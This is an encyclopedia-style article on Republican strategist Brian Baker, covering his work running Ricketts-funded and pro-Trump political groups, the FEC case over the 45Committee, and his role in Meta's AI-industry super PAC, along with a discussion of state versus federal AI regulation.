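# Brian Baker, Republican strategist and head of political groups funded by the Ricketts family and Meta

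## Baker's early career and the Ricketts family's Ending Spending groups

Brian Baker is an American lawyer and Republican political strategist. From 2010 he ran groups that spent money on US elections for the family of Joe Ricketts, the billionaire founder of the brokerage TD Ameritrade. In September 2025 Meta, the company that owns Facebook, named him to help run its spending on state elections in support of candidates friendly to the AI industry. Elected legislators write AI law, so a strategist who directs millions of dollars for or against candidates can affect that law.

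Before his work for Ricketts, Baker advised two Republican senators, Bob Dole of Kansas and Richard Shelby of Alabama, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom that profiled the Ricketts groups in January 2013. The profiles don't give his job titles or dates. Brian Baker is a common name, but LittleSis' *Brian Baker*, an entry in a database of political and business ties, lists the president of Ricketts's first group with several former Shelby aides, which is evidence that he is the same Baker who advised Shelby.

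### How a Ricketts dollar travelled

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It spends mostly on independent expenditures, which are ads and other messages that urge voters to support or oppose a candidate and are produced without any campaign's involvement. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit is a tax-exempt "social welfare" group that may do some election work and generally does not have to name its donors.

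Ricketts founded a nonprofit and a super PAC in 2010. The nonprofit, originally called Taxpayers Against Earmarks, became Ending Spending Inc. in 2011. The super PAC began as the Ending Spending Fund and was renamed the Ending Spending Action Fund in 2012 and ESAFund in 2015, according to Ballotpedia's *ESAFund*. Baker was president of the super PAC and, by early 2013, chairman and general counsel of the nonprofit. In a 2010 statement, he had identified Ricketts as chairman of both groups.

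Money that went through the super PAC is easy to trace because the group had to report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that keeps federal campaign-finance records. Ricketts gave $1.16 million of the roughly $1.18 million it raised in the 2010 elections. ProPublica's *Ending Spending Fund Independent Expenditures*, drawn from the group's FEC filings, lists a payment of $594,438 on 19 October 2010 to the Herald Group, a Washington public affairs firm, for media opposing Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader of the Senate. Fox News' *"The Ending Spending Fund" Ad Goes After Reid* describes the television advertisement that Nevada voters saw, "Shady", in which a woman in a diner reads about Reid's spending requests.

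The Huffington Post (2010) noticed the Nevada payment the following day but found little more than a Florida accountant's address, and it asked who was behind the group. Baker contacted the site a day later and said Ricketts was so far the sole donor to both the super PAC and the nonprofit.

That voluntary statement is more informative about the nonprofit's funding than the official record. The Center for Public Integrity found that the group's 2010 tax return showed revenue of $1.3 million and expenses of $1.2 million, but the public has no right to the donors' names. During the 2012 Republican primaries, the nonprofit reported an "electioneering communication" to the FEC, the legal term for an advertisement that mentions a candidate but does not ask for a vote. This was a series of videos in which ten presidential candidates answered questions about the federal budget, and the FEC report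 shows that Ricketts himself provided the full $357,500. Another of the nonprofit's advertisements told voters to replace "budget bandits" in Congress but named nobody, so the group did not have to report it to the FEC.

The nonprofit also gave the super PAC in-kind contributions, meaning goods or services instead of cash. The super PAC's filings list the nonprofit as the donor but don't show who funded it. These contributions were small, totaling $20,672 in 2010. For 2012, the Center for Public Integrity counted about $176,000, while the profile *Ending Spending Action Fund* by FactCheck.org, a project of the Annenberg Public Policy Center, put the total at about $194,000. A larger donor to the nonprofit could have supported the super PAC in the same way and stayed anonymous.

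Baker's later work also involved Section 527 organisations, which are groups organised under US tax law to influence elections. Federal super PACs fall under Section 527 too, but people mostly use the label for groups outside the FEC's system. Meta chose this form for the state-level groups that the press calls super PACs. How much voters can learn about a state-level group depends a good deal on the state. Ending Spending's nearest equivalent was a Wisconsin fund that spent $245,000 on an advertisement for the Republican governor, Scott Walker, in the 2012 recall election. Wisconsin did not require groups of that type to disclose their donors, and the Center for Public Integrity could not tell who had paid.

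### From earmarks to Senate races

Earmarks are items that members of Congress insert into spending bills for particular projects, often in their own districts. Taxpayers Against Earmarks wanted to abolish them. Its website mapped earmarks and sorted every member of Congress into "heroes" and "hooligans". Congress banned earmarks within months, so the group took its new name and turned to the national debt and government spending in general. Its new categories for members were "spending sheriffs" and "budget bandits".

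The super PAC grew much faster than the cause it was founded to promote. The table lists its main targets in its first three election cycles. The amounts come from ProPublica for 2010, Ballotpedia for 2012 and FactCheck.org for 2014. The 2014 amounts run only to late September.

| Contest | What the super PAC paid for | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, Nevada Senate | Against Harry Reid (Democrat) | $862,432 | Reid won |
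| 2010, South Carolina House | Against John Spratt (Democrat) | $186,334 | Spratt lost |
| 2010, Texas House | Against Chet Edwards (Democrat) | $71,334 | Edwards lost |
| 2010, Idaho House | For Walt Minnick (Democrat) | $29,900 | Minnick lost |
| 2012, president | Against Barack Obama (Democrat) | $5,172,804 | Obama won |
| 2012, president | For Mitt Romney (Republican) | $4,737,866 | Romney lost |
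| 2012, Nebraska Senate | For Deb Fischer (Republican) | $856,735 | Fischer won |
| 2012, Nebraska Senate | Against Bob Kerrey (Democrat) | $653,776 | Kerrey lost |
| 2014, Michigan Senate | Against Gary Peters (Democrat) | nearly $2.4 million | Peters won |
| 2014, Georgia Senate | Against Michelle Nunn (Democrat) | $1.6 million | Nunn lost |
| 2014, Georgia Senate primary | Against Phil Gingrey (Republican) | nearly $1.2 million | Gingrey lost |
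| 2014, New Hampshire Senate | Against Jeanne Shaheen (Democrat) | $1.2 million | Shaheen won |

The super PAC's clearest success was in Nebraska, the Ricketts family's home state. Fischer, a state legislator, was not the favourite in the May 2012 Republican primary. In the last days, the super PAC spent about $255,000 on advertising to promote her and attack the state's attorney general, Jon Bruning, and she won. It is hard to say how much the advertising contributed, since Sarah Palin, the party's 2008 vice-presidential candidate, had also endorsed her.

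In September 2012 the super PAC announced that it would spend $10 million supporting Romney and $2 million on congressional races. Ricketts gave it $11.3 million that month, including one cheque for $5.48 million, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *Spending millions to end spending* (2012). Over the whole election cycle he gave about $12.2 million of the $14 million it raised, through his holding company. The casino owner Sheldon Adelson and his wife Miriam gave $575,000 each. The super PAC made $13.25 million in independent expenditures, three quarters of it on the presidential race, which Romney lost. OpenSecrets, a campaign-finance research group, found that only 15.3 percent of the super PAC's 2012 spending achieved the result it wanted, according to Ballotpedia.

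The poor results did not deter Ricketts for long. After a quiet 2013, in which the super PAC spent $200,000 against the Democrat who won the Virginia governorship, it had spent nearly $7.4 million on the 2014 elections by late September. Influence Explorer's *Ending Spending Action Fund (2014 cycle)* lists a final total of $22.6 million, so about two thirds of the spending came in the last weeks of the campaign or in runoffs afterward. Late targets included Democratic Senators Mary Landrieu of Louisiana and Mark Udall of Colorado, who both lost.

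### The claim to be nonpartisan

In October 2010, Baker described both groups as "nonpartisan", and for years afterwards the super PAC's website promised to support fiscally conservative candidates "regardless of party affiliation". Ricketts belongs to no party. In a video for his political action committee, quoted by the public radio station KUER (2012), he said that Ronald Reagan had drawn him into the Republican Party and that "Bush pushed me out because he spent too much money".

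Minnick, a Democratic congressman, is the best evidence for the claim because the super PAC paid for radio advertising in his favour. (The Sunlight Foundation's *Super PAC profile* (2012) lists him among the group's targets, but the FEC filings show, and Fox News reported, that it supported him.) NPR's 2014 statement that Ending Spending "has always backed Republicans", preserved in Connecticut Public's *A Political Family, Funding And Running On Both Sides Of The Aisle*, is therefore slightly too strong. But the $29,900 spent on him was 2.6 percent of that year's independent expenditures, and Ballotpedia lists no Democrat whom the super PAC supported in 2012 or 2016. In 2012 it spent $6.67 million against Democrats, $6.45 million for Republicans and $124,181 against a Republican.

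The group could also cite the Republicans it had opposed. Besides Bruning and Gingrey, these included Walter Jones, a North Carolina congressman, in 2014, and three candidates in Louisiana and Kansas in 2016, on whom it spent about $2.9 million. But each of these contests included another Republican, and a Republican won the seat.

The super PAC was interested in fiscal policy but pursued it almost entirely through one party. It spent roughly $750,000 opposing Jones in the primary, which he won. Baker called opposing him "an easy and obvious choice" because Jones had voted with President Obama more than any other House Republican. That reason was about Jones's agreement with a Democrat, whereas a nonpartisan test would have been his record on spending. In January 2016, the super PAC ran a $600,000 advertisement in Iowa against Bernie Sanders, then a candidate for the Democratic presidential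 nomination. Baker did talk about the debt in that case, calling Sanders "a trainwreck" on the issue and his rival Hillary Clinton only "a five-car pile-up".

### The "Ricketts Plan" of May 2012

On 17 May 2012 the New York Times published an article, available on Truthout as *GOP Super PAC Weighs Hard-Line Attack on Obama*, about a 54-page proposal for a $10 million campaign against Obama, subtitled "The Ricketts Plan to End His Spending for Good". The strategists behind it wanted to tie the president to Jeremiah Wright, his former pastor, whose sermons on race and on the attacks of 11 September 2001 had caused trouble for Obama in 2008. Television and newspaper advertisements would run around the Democratic convention, and banners would fly overhead for four hours. The strategists expected accusations of race-baiting and suggested hiring a black conservative as spokesman to answer them.

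According to the Times, Ricketts had commissioned the proposal and the advertising consultant Fred Davis had overseen it. The strategists had presented it in Chicago the week before to members of the Ricketts family and their associates, and it was awaiting Ricketts's approval. Baker told the Times the day before publication that Ricketts had been looking at several ideas for advertisements and had not yet chosen one.

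Within hours of publication, Baker issued a firmer statement on Ricketts's behalf, which Joe Ricketts has kept on his website. Baker said that Ricketts was "neither the author nor the funder" of the plan, which outside vendors had submitted as one of several proposals. He added that it reflected "an approach to politics that Mr. Ricketts rejects" and that Ricketts's efforts would concern only fiscal policy. Bellantoni (2012) noted in an update to *Conservative Super PAC Planning 'Provocative' Attack on Obama* that by early afternoon the organisers were saying that the Wright advertisements would not run. Obama's campaign and Romney had both condemned the plan. Romney spent the day answering questions about an advertisement he had not requested and that coordination rules barred him from helping to plan. The Bangor Daily News (2012) concluded that super PACs and their donors can "go rogue"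 at a candidate's expense.

Nobody disputes that the document was real. One of the strategists confirmed its contents to the Associated Press on condition of anonymity, according to El Diario NY's *Billionaire won't air Jeremiah Wright campaign ads*. The two accounts differ over how involved Ricketts was. "Commissioned" and "neither the author nor the funder" can both be true if Ricketts or his staff invited a pitch and the consultants paid to prepare it, but neither account reports this. The proposal opens with a remark it attributes to Ricketts about an unused Wright advertisement from 2008: "If the nation had seen that ad, they'd never have elected Barack Obama." In his statement, Baker did not confirm or deny that Ricketts said this. It is also unclear when Ricketts rejected the proposal. Baker said on Wednesday that no decision had been made, and on Thursday that the plan was "never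 a plan to be accepted". Ricketts may have disliked it from the start, or he may have rejected it because of the publicity.

### Baker's pay

Tax rules let a 501(c)(4) nonprofit keep its donors private but require it to disclose what it pays its officers. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, obtained Ending Spending Inc.'s 2017 tax return and reported the figures in *Dark money group Ending Spending spent nearly $3 million in 2017*. ("Dark money" is political spending by groups that conceal some or all of their donors.) The nonprofit paid Baker, by then its president and general counsel, $430,886 in 2016 and $2.895 million in 2017, an increase of 572 percent. The 2017 sum was more than the $2.812 million the group had paid him from 2010 through 2016.

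The group's income fell from $11.1 million in 2016 to $1 million in 2017. Its spending fell from $7.5 million to $5.4 million over the same period, and Baker's pay made up 53 percent of its 2017 spending.

CREW argued that none of the group's visible activity that year accounted for the rise. The group spent nearly $1.3 million on political activity, which matches its reported spending on a special election for a House seat in Georgia. It gave away $135,000 in grants, down from more than $2.5 million the year before. Its website had shown little more than an "under construction" notice since early 2017. The return lists the money as base pay rather than a bonus.

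The group's only justification for the raise was a sentence in its 2017 return, where it wrote that an "independent, non-interested board of directors" had reviewed and approved its officers' compensation. The return lists one board member, Joe Ricketts. His son Todd had served on the board in earlier years but is not listed on the 2017 return. CREW presumed that he had left when Donald Trump picked him for a post at the Commerce Department, a nomination he later withdrew. The board may have been independent in the narrow sense that Joe Ricketts did not profit from Baker's salary, but he had founded the group, Baker advised his family on politics, and he was apparently the only person who approved the raise. CREW's article includes no comment from Baker or Joe Ricketts.

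### The groups after 2018

The super PAC remained active on a smaller scale. In the 2018 elections it made $4.7 million in independent expenditures, including $1.7 million against Beto O'Rourke, the Democrat who narrowly lost the Texas Senate race, according to ProPublica's *Esafund Independent Expenditures*. ProPublica's *Esafund* shows that it raised $9.75 million in the 2020 cycle, including $5.1 million in a single reporting period before the Georgia Senate runoffs of January 2021, where both Republicans it supported lost. In 2022 its largest target was Patty Murray, a Democratic senator from Washington state, who won re-election. ProPublica records just over $1 million in spending on her race.

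The super PAC took in another $3 million in the second quarter of 2024, according to ProPublica's *Esafund JUL QUARTERLY Filings*. It spent at least $2.6 million that cycle to help Deb Fischer keep the Nebraska seat she first won with its support in 2012, according to Ballotpedia's *Joe Ricketts*.

ProPublica's summary of the 2020 filings does not show whether Baker still ran the super PAC. It lists the treasurer, Nancy Watkins, the Florida accountant whose address had puzzled reporters in 2010, but no president. In March 2023, the super PAC received $1,817 from Future45, a pro-Trump super PAC that Baker also led, according to ProPublica's *PAC Contributions to Esafund in the 2024 cycle*.

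## Future45 and the 45Committee: spending for Donald Trump from 2016

The Ricketts family initially opposed Donald Trump in the 2016 presidential race. They gave $5.5 million to Our Principles PAC, a super PAC that tried to keep him from winning the Republican nomination. After he won it, Baker announced on the family's behalf in September 2016 that they would support him.

They supported Trump through two existing groups, and Baker was president of both. Future45, a super PAC, had to name its donors, while the 45Committee, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, did not. Both names refer to the 45th president, whom voters would choose that November.

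Republican operatives launched Future45 and the 45Committee in October 2015 to attack Hillary Clinton. They planned to "quickly assemble ads" from whatever came up in her campaign, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in a complaint by the Campaign Legal Center (2018), a nonprofit that litigates over election law. Both groups were then largely inactive during the Republican primaries. According to Politico, Todd Ricketts, Joe's son, essentially took them over in September 2016 and began calling other very rich donors, many of whom had also opposed Trump.

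### Raising the money

The Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* collects press accounts of how Todd Ricketts raised money. Politico reported that he was courting donors who wanted to help Trump anonymously, and that he stressed the 45Committee's right to take unlimited donations and keep donors' names secret. A fundraiser outside the effort told Politico there was "a substantial appetite for a nondisclosing vehicle, because it's embarrassing to support Trump".

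Sheldon and Miriam Adelson, who had given to Ending Spending in 2012, were the largest donors the press identified. CNN reported on 1 October 2016 that the Ricketts family had told associates that the couple had pledged $25 million. Todd Ricketts said that week that he had $35 million in the bank and hoped to reach $70 million. CNN could not establish how the Adelsons would divide their money between the two groups, and only Future45 would have to disclose its share.

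The 45Committee took in $46.4 million in the year to March 2017, including four gifts of $7.5 million from donors it did not name.

### What the groups bought

Between 4 October and 5 November 2016, the 45Committee made $21,339,015 in independent expenditures, all of them for Trump or against Clinton. Future45 spent $20.7 million over the same weeks, all of it against Clinton, according to the Federal Election Commission's *First General Counsel's Report* of August 2019. Together, the two groups spent about $42 million in the last month of the campaign. The 45Committee, a nonprofit, spent slightly more on the election in those weeks than Future45, a super PAC, although it later told the FEC that Future45 was the electoral group and that its own work was mainly on issues.

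The Campaign Legal Center's *Holding 45Committee Accountable for Violating Disclosure Laws*, a web page about its lawsuit, gives a higher figure for the nonprofit's spending on the presidential race, "as much as $38 million". The Center's own complaint put election spending at $22 million, which matches what 45Committee reported.

The 45Committee aired 5,241 television spots in those five weeks, mostly in Pennsylvania, North Carolina and Florida. This was more than the Republican National Committee aired. One advertisement, "Strong Again", attacked Clinton as a career politician, called Trump a "proven job creator" and showed a ballot with his name lit up. A narrator then told viewers that change would start with their vote on 8 November, and a picture of Trump followed. When Clinton's campaign disputed the accuracy of another of the group's advertisements and asked stations to drop it, lawyers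 for both groups wrote back the day before the election, arguing that pulling it would cause "irreparable harm".

Baker made the same case to the New York Times that October. The country needed "a builder and a proven job creator", he said, whereas Clinton, after 40 years in politics, was "no change at all". His argument for Trump did not mention the national debt, although in 2012 he had said that Joe Ricketts's political efforts would concern only fiscal policy.

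### Whether the 45Committee should have registered

In August 2018 the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC, which the agency numbered MUR 7486 ("matter under review"). The complaint alleged that the 45Committee met the federal definition of a political committee and had broken the law by not registering as one. Registration would have required the group to report its finances regularly and to name everyone who gave it more than $200 in a year.

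The legal test for a political committee has two parts. First, a group must have raised or spent more than $1,000 in a calendar year to influence federal elections, and the 45Committee accepted that it had. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court worried that this threshold alone would cover groups that only discuss issues, so it limited the term to organisations that a candidate controls or whose "major purpose" is to nominate or elect a candidate. The FEC has never set a percentage for the second part. It considers each group's spending, public statements and fundraising appeals case by case.

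Most of the argument was about which period to measure. The table's figures come from the FEC lawyers' report. Political spending here means independent expenditures plus electioneering communications, which name a candidate but don't ask for a vote.

| Period | Independent expenditures | Electioneering communications | Total spending | Political share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year 2016 | $21,339,015 | $671,320 | $42,564,823 (estimate) | 51.7% |
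| Fiscal year, April 2016 to March 2017 | $21,650,515 | $671,320 | $45,556,334 | 49.0% |
| Lifetime, from April 2015 | $23,026,077 | $838,989 | $59,854,457 | 39.9% |

The Campaign Legal Center relied on the first row in its complaint. No tax return covers calendar year 2016, because the group's fiscal year starts in April, so the center estimated the total. It added the $1.0 million the group spent before April 2016 to the $45.6 million it spent in the following fiscal year, then subtracted $4 million for early 2017. The $4 million figure came from press reports, one of which cited a senior official of the group. If the group had spent less than about $2.5 million in early 2017, the political share for 2016 would drop below half.

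The 45Committee favored the calculation in the second row, replying that political spending had been less than half of its total spending in every fiscal year and less than 37 percent over its lifetime. Independent expenditures alone made up 47.5 percent in the year of the election. The group's treasurer added that the share stayed under 50 percent even if all of that year's operating costs, which she put at $447,431, counted as political. By those figures, the share would be 49.98 percent, about $8,900 short of half.

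The margin is too small to be conclusive, particularly since the FEC's lawyers doubted the figure for operating costs. The group's tax return for the same year lists about $2.1 million for research, legal work, accounting, travel and similar items. Some of that presumably supported issue campaigns. But if all of it was overhead, and is divided proportionally between the group's political and other work, the political share for the fiscal year would be 51.4 percent.

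In August 2019 the lawyers recommended that the commissioners authorise subpoenas and find "reason to believe" the group had broken the law, a finding that opens an investigation. They noted that neither the FEC nor any court had required a majority of spending to be political. They also relied on Todd Ricketts's reported pitch to donors, the group's name and Baker's remarks about Clinton in the Times, which they treated as evidence of the organisation's purpose because he was its president.

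### How the commissioners voted

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. An investigation needs four votes however many commissioners are present. On 23 June 2020 there were only four commissioners, and they split 2-2, with Steven Walther and Ellen Weintraub voting to proceed and Caroline Hunter and Trey Trainor voting against, according to the FEC's *Amended Certification* (2020). Motions to dismiss the complaint and to close the file also failed that day.

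The commissioners tried again on 2 December 2021. The Federal Election Commission's *Certification for MUR 7486* (2021) shows that Walther, Weintraub and Shana Broussard voted to proceed. Trainor and Sean Cooksey voted no, and Allen Dickerson abstained. Votes on closing the file tied 3-3 that day and again on 11 January 2022, as the commission's *Certification* (2022) shows. The commissioners closed the file by 4-1 on 29 August 2022, without an investigation or penalty. The commission's public case page, *MUR #7486*, lists the outcome as "Dismissed-Other".

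Cooksey and Trainor, the two Republicans who voted no in 2021, explained their votes in *Statement of Reasons* the day after the case closed. They called the focus on one election year "statistical cherry-picking" and wanted to measure at least a full election cycle, preferably the group's whole existence. They dismissed the evidence about the group's purpose as thinly sourced news articles that often relied on anonymous quotations.

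Their point about anonymous sources is fair for the accounts of Todd Ricketts's fundraising, but Baker spoke to the Times under his own name. Measuring by election cycle doesn't help the group either, because the complaint's estimate for 2016 already includes everything the group had spent since its founding in April 2015. Its share for the full 2015–16 cycle is therefore also 51.7 percent. Only the lifetime measure takes the share well below half, because it adds about $17 million that the group spent after the election, little of it on campaigns. Broussard and Weintraub replied in *Statement of Reasons* that nothing in the law is based on a group's lifetime spending, while the $1,000 threshold applies to a calendar year.

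Cooksey and Trainor's argument about time was stronger. The law allows five years to seek a penalty, and the FEC's lawyers had said that period could run out as early as 14 October 2021. The second vote came seven weeks after that date. Dickerson gave the same reason for abstaining, in a statement the FEC released with the case file. He also objected to holding a case open until new commissioners arrived, which he called an effort to "commission shop". But the time limit does not explain the two votes against investigating in June 2020, when more than a year remained.

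### The lawsuits

The Campaign Legal Center had already sued the FEC in March 2020 for failing to act on the complaint. The FEC needed four commissioners' votes to defend itself and got two, so nobody appeared for it in court. In November 2021 a judge ruled by default that the delay was contrary to law and ordered the agency to act within 30 days. If the FEC ignores such an order, the law lets the complainant sue the accused group directly.

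The FEC voted on 2 December, within the 30 days, but confidentiality rules barred it from disclosing the vote while its file remained open. The judge, unaware of the vote, let the Campaign Legal Center proceed, and it sued the 45Committee in April 2022. The 45Committee sued the FEC in June and dropped that case in September, two weeks after the FEC closed the file, according to the Federal Election Commission's *45Committee, Inc. v. FEC (22-1749)*.

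The December vote became public when the FEC closed the file, and this led the district court to dismiss the Campaign Legal Center's suit in 2023. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the dismissal on 8 October 2024 (Justia, *Campaign Legal Center v. 45Committee, Inc*, 2024). The judges held that the FEC had been told only to act, and that a vote on whether to investigate counted as acting even if it failed. Neither court decided whether the 45Committee's major purpose was electoral, so the donors' names stayed private.

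The original suit against the FEC outlasted the one against the 45Committee. On 29 April 2025, the commissioners voted 3-1 to authorise a defence in the original suit and two other cases, one vote short of the four required, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Certification* (2025). But they agreed unanimously that the agency's lawyers should appear in court.

### After the election

With Trump in office, the 45Committee focused mostly on his appointments and legislation. By early February 2017, it had spent about $4 million promoting his Cabinet nominees. It later campaigned to confirm Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh to the Supreme Court, and it ran a tax advertisement called "Real Tax Slayer" in December 2017. In the fiscal year that included the 2016 election, it gave $3.6 million to other organisations, including the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby with a large election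 budget.

In April 2018 the 45Committee spent $167,669 on two advertisements with nearly the same script, urging Senators Joe Manchin of West Virginia and Joe Donnelly of Indiana to confirm Mike Pompeo as secretary of state. Both were Democrats up for re-election that year. The group made another $1.7 million in independent expenditures in the 2018 cycle. Future45 and the 45Committee also ran advertisements against socialism that year.

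ProPublica's *45Committee Inc* lists the nonprofit's last election report of the cycle in July 2018, for $380,000, and by August 2019 the FEC's lawyers thought the group was inactive. Future45 lasted longer, and it too drew a complaint. In 2021 the Campaign Legal Center accused five national super PACs, some Republican and some Democratic, and including Future45, of having "established and financed" 18 smaller ones between 2017 and 2020 without proper disclosure. Future45's lawyers filed a response that September (Future45, 2021).

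## Baker's work for Mark Zuckerberg and his public case on AI

By April 2022, while Future45 was still active, Baker was speaking to reporters for Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, and Zuckerberg's wife, Priscilla Chan. Many Trump supporters distrusted Zuckerberg. The New York Times reported in September 2024 that he had hired Baker to improve his standing with right-wing media and Republican officials.

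### The election donations

In 2020 Zuckerberg and Chan gave $328 million to the Center for Tech and Civic Life and $69.5 million to the Center for Election Innovation and Research, two nonprofits that passed the money to election offices to help run voting during the pandemic. Republicans called the grants "Zuckerbucks" and said they had raised turnout in Democratic areas, and 28 states later barred private funding of election administration, according to Fortune (2024).

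The Times placed Baker's hiring after this criticism but gave no date. Later reports dated the hiring "ahead of the 2024 election", which is true but makes the relationship sound newer than it was. The Washington Times (2022) quoted Baker as the couple's spokesman on 12 April 2022: "They are not donating for something like this, ever again." He appears to be the same Baker who ran the Ricketts groups. An article excerpted in NetChoice's *These firms helped elect Democrats. Now they work for Big Tech* says the Brian Baker who helped with Zuckerberg's election grants "has close ties to prominent Republican donors".

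Baker defended the 2020 grants even as he promised there would be no more. He said that Zuckerberg and Chan had disclosed their gift and had no part in deciding where the money went. Six days later, The Washington Times (2022) reported his argument that the money had reached 2,500 municipalities and that everyone who applied had received some. The article also cited figures from the Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog group. In Georgia, private grants averaged $5.33 per resident in counties that Joe Biden won and $1.41 in counties that Trump won. In Pennsylvania the averages were $2.85 and $0.60. These figures could be consistent with Baker's argument, which was about who could get a grant rather than how much each place got.

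In the months before the 2024 election, Baker told Trump and his top aides that Zuckerberg had no plans to make similar donations. The Times attributed this to one unnamed person familiar with the discussions. Baker had said the same in public two years earlier. Zuckerberg also said so in a letter to Congress in August 2024, writing that his goal was "to be neutral and not play a role one way or another", as quoted in Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg has entered his libertarian era* (2024). Baker presumably gave the message credibility with Trump's circle because he had led two groups that spent heavily to elect Trump in 2016.

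It is unclear how much Baker achieved. Trump had accused Zuckerberg of a "plot" against him and threatened Zuckerberg with prison, but they spoke by phone twice that summer. The Times did not report that Baker arranged either call.

It is unclear whether Baker still works for Zuckerberg personally. Coverage from 2025 and 2026 connects him with Meta's election groups and mentions his earlier work for Zuckerberg only as background.

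Baker's promise covered grants to election offices but not campaign spending. In August 2025, a year after Zuckerberg's letter, Meta launched a group to support candidates in California. A month later it launched a second group for other states and gave Baker a leading role.

### The launch of the American Technology Excellence Project

Meta announced the American Technology Excellence Project (ATEP) on 23 September 2025 through the Axios article *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation*. Meta spokesperson Rachel Holland said the company was putting "tens of millions" of dollars into it.

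Meta said that Baker and Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm, would run ATEP together, so some press reports are only partly accurate in treating Baker as its head. Quartz put the group "under the leadership of" Baker but added that Hilltop would also manage it. The pairing suited a group that planned to support candidates of both parties.

Holland gave ATEP three aims: to promote and defend American technology companies and leadership, to advocate for AI progress, and to put parents in charge of how their children use apps and AI. The third is in a sense a call for child-safety rules. The law Meta advocates on its political engagement page would require app stores to check a child's age and get a parent's approval before a download, which would put much of the work on the companies that run the stores, chiefly Apple and Google, and less on Meta.

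Meta would not yet say which states ATEP would start with. Holland also said the company had not decided how many people the group would employ.

### What Baker has said about AI

Baker's known public comments on AI are three sentences, all apparently from one written statement that Meta gave reporters for the launch. CIO Dive quoted the first two, in which Baker said that "America's innovation edge is at a crossroads" and that the country needed state legislators who would "champion our tech future, not cede it to global adversaries". Quartz quoted the second sentence and a third: "We'll fight to keep the US ahead of the curve."

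None of the three sentences contains the word "AI". Baker also did not name China, mention any state law or say what would make one good.

Meta's employees, rather than Baker, made the more specific claims. Brian Rice, its vice president of public policy, spoke of "a growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" that threatened innovation and investment in AI. "Patchwork" is the industry's usual word for AI laws that differ from state to state. Holland said that poorly crafted state proposals, of which legislators had introduced 1,100 that year, could hurt the United States in its AI race with China. Baker presumably had no strong objection to these claims, since he put his name to a campaign built on them.

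### The patchwork argument

Across the launch statements, Meta argues that state rules slow American AI companies down and that this helps foreign rivals gain ground. It concludes that the states need legislators who favour the industry.

Much of the industry makes the same argument. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a $100 million super PAC network called Leading the Future. Fortune (2025) reported that the network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

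Meta's main evidence for the first premise was the number of bills, but reports of the launch disagree about what that number includes. Axios described 1,100 "tech policy proposals", whereas CIO Dive, citing a statement from Meta, described more than 1,100 "AI-related bills". A bill on teenagers' social media accounts would be a tech policy proposal but not necessarily an AI-related bill.

Either way, the figure counts bills introduced, which impose no duties unless they pass. Quartz cited a National Conference of State Legislatures count showing that 38 states had adopted AI laws in 2025 by the time of the launch. That count doesn't give an exact pass rate because it covers states rather than laws, but for even half of the 1,100 bills to have become law, those states would have had to pass an average of more than 14 each.

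Many AI laws also regulate particular uses, such as faked images in political advertising, rather than the developers of AI models. California has gone further than most states in trying to regulate developers directly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024. Bowden (2025), in *Meta Launches Super PAC to Influence AI Regulation*, cited a later California bill, SB 53, as an example of what the industry was facing. Newsom signed it within a week of ATEP's launch. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, a real but fairly light obligation for a company of Meta's size.

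The experts CIO Dive interviewed disagreed about how much state laws matter to AI companies. Lucas Hansen, founder of the nonprofit CivAI, found it "a bit surprising" that companies were fighting so hard, because the proposed requirements were not stringent. He said the companies were preparing for tougher demands later. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, thought state laws were "becoming a real threat to AI companies" and saw the super PAC as a sign of this: "Companies don't start a super PAC for issues that don't matter." Meta lists Castro's think tank among the outside groups it worked with in 2025.

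Castro's inference shows that Meta expects state laws to matter, but Hansen's explanation fits the same facts. Neither expert named a product that a state law had delayed. Meta says it is investing "hundreds of billions of dollars" in AI, so the laws passed so far have not stopped it from spending heavily. It might have spent more without them, but the launch coverage contains no estimate of what they cost the company.

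The first premise is therefore a weak description of 2025 but more plausible as a forecast. If several large states adopted strict, conflicting rules for the same models, compliance could become a serious cost.

The second premise, that foreign rivals would gain, needs more support than Meta or Baker gave it. A state law generally applies to anyone who offers a product in that state, so a Chinese company with customers in California would also have to follow California's rules. American companies would lose ground only if state rules slowed their model development, or their business outside the state, enough to matter compared with chips, electricity and talent. A requirement to publish a safety plan is unlikely to slow them that much, but a rule that delayed new models by many months could, and critics of regulation are right to worry about such rules.

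ATEP's strategy also doesn't fit the complaint that state laws differ. Electing friendlier legislators in some states won't make those laws uniform and may make them differ more. The strategy makes more sense if the aim is fewer or lighter state laws.

### National rules or state rules

The best case for uniform national rules doesn't depend on China. A developer usually releases one model for the whole country and cannot easily build a different one for each state. If states set different definitions, deadlines and tests, the company must either follow all of them or follow the strictest everywhere. If it follows the strictest, one state's legislators in effect decide for people elsewhere who cannot vote them out. Small companies suffer most because they have fewer lawyers. The federal government can also take steps that would be awkward for a single state, such as blocking a dangerous model's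 release nationwide.

This case assumes there will be national rules, while the best case for state action begins with the lack of them. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI laws for ten years in President Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill Act, but the proposal did not get enough votes. Alla Valente, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CIO Dive that it was "very clear" there would be no federal regulation. Blocking state laws without replacing them would leave many AI products with no AI-specific rules. States can also try different approaches and correct their mistakes, and Congress can copy whatever works.

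On balance, the patchwork argument is a good reason for Congress to pass a standard, but it gives states little reason to wait for one.

### Where federal preemption stands

Preemption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2026 members of Congress began to combine it with new duties for AI companies, which the 2025 proposal did not include.

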